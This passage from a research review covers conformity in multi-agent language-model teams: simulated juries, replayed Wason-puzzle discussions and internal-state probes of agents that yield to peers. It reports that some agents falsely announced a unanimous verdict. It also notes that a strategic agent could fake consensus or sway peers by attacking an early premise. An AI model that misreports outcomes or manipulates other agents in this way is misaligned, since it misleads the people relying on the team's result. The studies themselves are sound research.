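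Ersoz ran GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout three times under each of three conditions. In two conditions, the prompts assigned eleven guilty votes and one not-guilty vote. In the third, the agents chose their own starting votes. The table shows the average number of vote changes per run.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Assigned votes, plus an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
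| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

Seventeen of the 18 juries hung, including all twelve that began 11–1. In those twelve, the dissenter never won over the other jurors, but the jury never convicted either. The one acquittal came from a Llama jury with no assigned votes and took only six vote changes, so at least half of the jurors, rather than a lone holdout, must already have favoured acquittal at the first count.

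Real lone holdouts also rarely turn a jury, so the agents' failure to reproduce the film's ending is not unusual. The agent juries differed from human juries in how many hung. Ersoz had no human jury for comparison, and the prompts may explain much of the agents' stubbornness. One character is described as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", and another as having no interest in evidence. Agents that stay in character should be hard to persuade. The models may also have known the film's plot.

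Some agents, mostly Llama ones, falsely announced that the jury was unanimous, described themselves leaving the room and wrote "THE END". This did not settle the case because the program counted the votes. In a team where one agent reports the outcome, a strategic member in that role could announce a false consensus.

### Replaying human discussions

Shao's model groups had the opposite problem. The source material was online discussions in which small groups, about four people on average, worked on a logic puzzle called the Wason card selection task. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, but many people get it wrong.

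For each of 100 groups, Shao created one agent per participant and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. The agents ran on one DeepSeek model in both ordinary chat mode and reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering.

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the agents almost always posted. Shao therefore also made the comparison using only the 45 groups in which every person took part. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1 per cent of these human groups, 85.2 per cent of the chat groups and 95.6 per cent of the reasoning groups.

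Groups often agreed on a wrong answer. The next table covers all 100 groups. The human figures are low partly because they count a silent person's old answer as final. The "disguised" puzzle replaced letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that a model could not recall the famous solution.

| Groups | All agreed, right | All agreed, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.0% | 13.0% |
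| Chat mode | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Chat mode, disguised puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, disguised puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% |

To find out how much of the agreement came from discussion, Shao stopped the agents from reading one another's messages on the original puzzle. The chat agents then reached full agreement in 31 per cent of groups, compared with 87 per cent when they could read the messages. Discussion raised the share of groups that agreed on the right answer from about 26 to 55 per cent, but it also raised the share that agreed on a wrong one from 5 to 32 per cent.

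The reasoning agents agreed in 91 per cent of groups even without messages, so most of them had probably abandoned their assigned answers and solved the puzzle alone. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they persuaded one another. It is also weak evidence that their answer is right, since they mostly agreed on a wrong answer to the disguised puzzle.

### Agents that yield but keep their premise

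Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, repeated Asch's experiment with language models and also examined the models' internal states. The questions required two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model first has to work out that the country is Spain. The experiment used only questions the agent had answered correctly alone. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again, without anyone mentioning Spain.

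A single peer changed an agent's answer in between 0 and 10 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The effect of three peers varied widely between models. When the three stated a false premise ("the country is Italy") along with the wrong capital, they succeeded about as often as when they gave only the wrong capital, or more often. For Gemma, the success rate rose from 25 to 52 per cent. When they conceded that the country was Spain but still named the wrong capital, they succeeded in 8 per cent of cases or fewer for three of the four models. A strategic member may therefore gain more by attacking an early step of an argument than by disputing its conclusion.

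As each agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate its internal state into words the model was close to producing. They measured how much more often the original premise, here Spain, appeared among the top 100 words or word pieces than an unrelated control did. A score of 0 means the premise appeared no more often than the control. The table shows the results with three peers. For the "hidden" columns, they replaced the agent's earlier answer in the transcript with a note that it had submitted one.

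| Model | Yielded, earlier answer visible | Yielded, hidden | Premise score after yielding, visible | Premise score after yielding, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (4 billion) | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion) | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Some of the agents that yielded still had a trace of the original premise in their internal state. When agents could see their earlier answer, the trace was strong in the smaller Qwen model but almost absent in Llama. In those runs, agents of three models never yielded on capital-city questions, so the evidence comes mainly from questions about people's birthplaces and universities. Ni and Zou call agents with this trace silent dissenters but don't claim that they privately believe their first answer. The model may work out the premise again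 whenever it reads the question. Artificially strengthening the premise sometimes brought back the original answer in the two Qwen models. In the smaller one, it did so in 41 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for a control premise.

Like the withheld dissent that Mansuri and colleagues measured, this is a reason not to count every agent that joins a majority as an extra judgment for the majority's answer. However, reading the internal states did not improve the vote. When three copies of a model debated freely, the answers the lens favoured were generally no more accurate than the ones the copies stated.

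### Why some teams yield and others do not

Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavy training on human feedback, which may teach a model to stick to its stated position. The comparison with Llama 4 Scout can't establish this, because the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-4o also isn't rigid in every setting. As the representative agent in tests by Ko and colleagues, it usually gave way on one task when all five advisers argued for the same wrong answer.

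That representative had instructions to base its choice on its advisers' answers, whereas the jury prompts gave each agent a character to maintain. The representative also faced five opponents, while most jurors were in a majority of eleven and faced only one. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the jurors' prompts would raise their stubbornness, and the size of the majority would lead each of its members to give the dissenter a smaller share of their trust.

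The kind of question probably matters too. A model that can work out an answer for itself has a reason to drop an assigned one, as Shao's reasoning agents did, but it has less to calculate in a murder trial with contested evidence. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, which had no right answer. The agents kept their assigned opinions more firmly than the students had, though the test covered only five groups with 20 people in total.

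Human results don't transfer directly to agents, partly because a person who holds out against a group risks its disapproval and may want to go home. Moscovici argued that a consistent minority is influential because others see it resist such pressure and infer that it is committed. An agent can repeat its position indefinitely because of one line in its prompt, so its persistence doesn't show how good its evidence is. It can also block a unanimous decision for as long as the program allows. Many agent teams also keep no record of past behaviour, so members can't know that a teammate misled them earlier.

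Unlike copies of one model, twelve jurors bring different experience to the evidence, so their first majority has some value as a pooled judgment. If eleven copies misread the evidence in the same way, their agreement adds little to one agent's opinion, and a twelfth agent running on another model might be the only independent check.

Small changes to a prompt can affect agents much more than money affected participants in an Asch-style experiment in Bern, where it lowered the error rate by eight points. Hiding one earlier answer raised the smaller Qwen model's rate of yielding by 81 points. Ersoz's instruction to be open-minded tripled Llama's vote changes but had no effect on GPT-4o. In Shao's replays, telling chat agents to stay faithful to their roles lowered full agreement from 98.7 to 81.7 per cent, but reminding them of their own starting answer on every turn did not lower it further.
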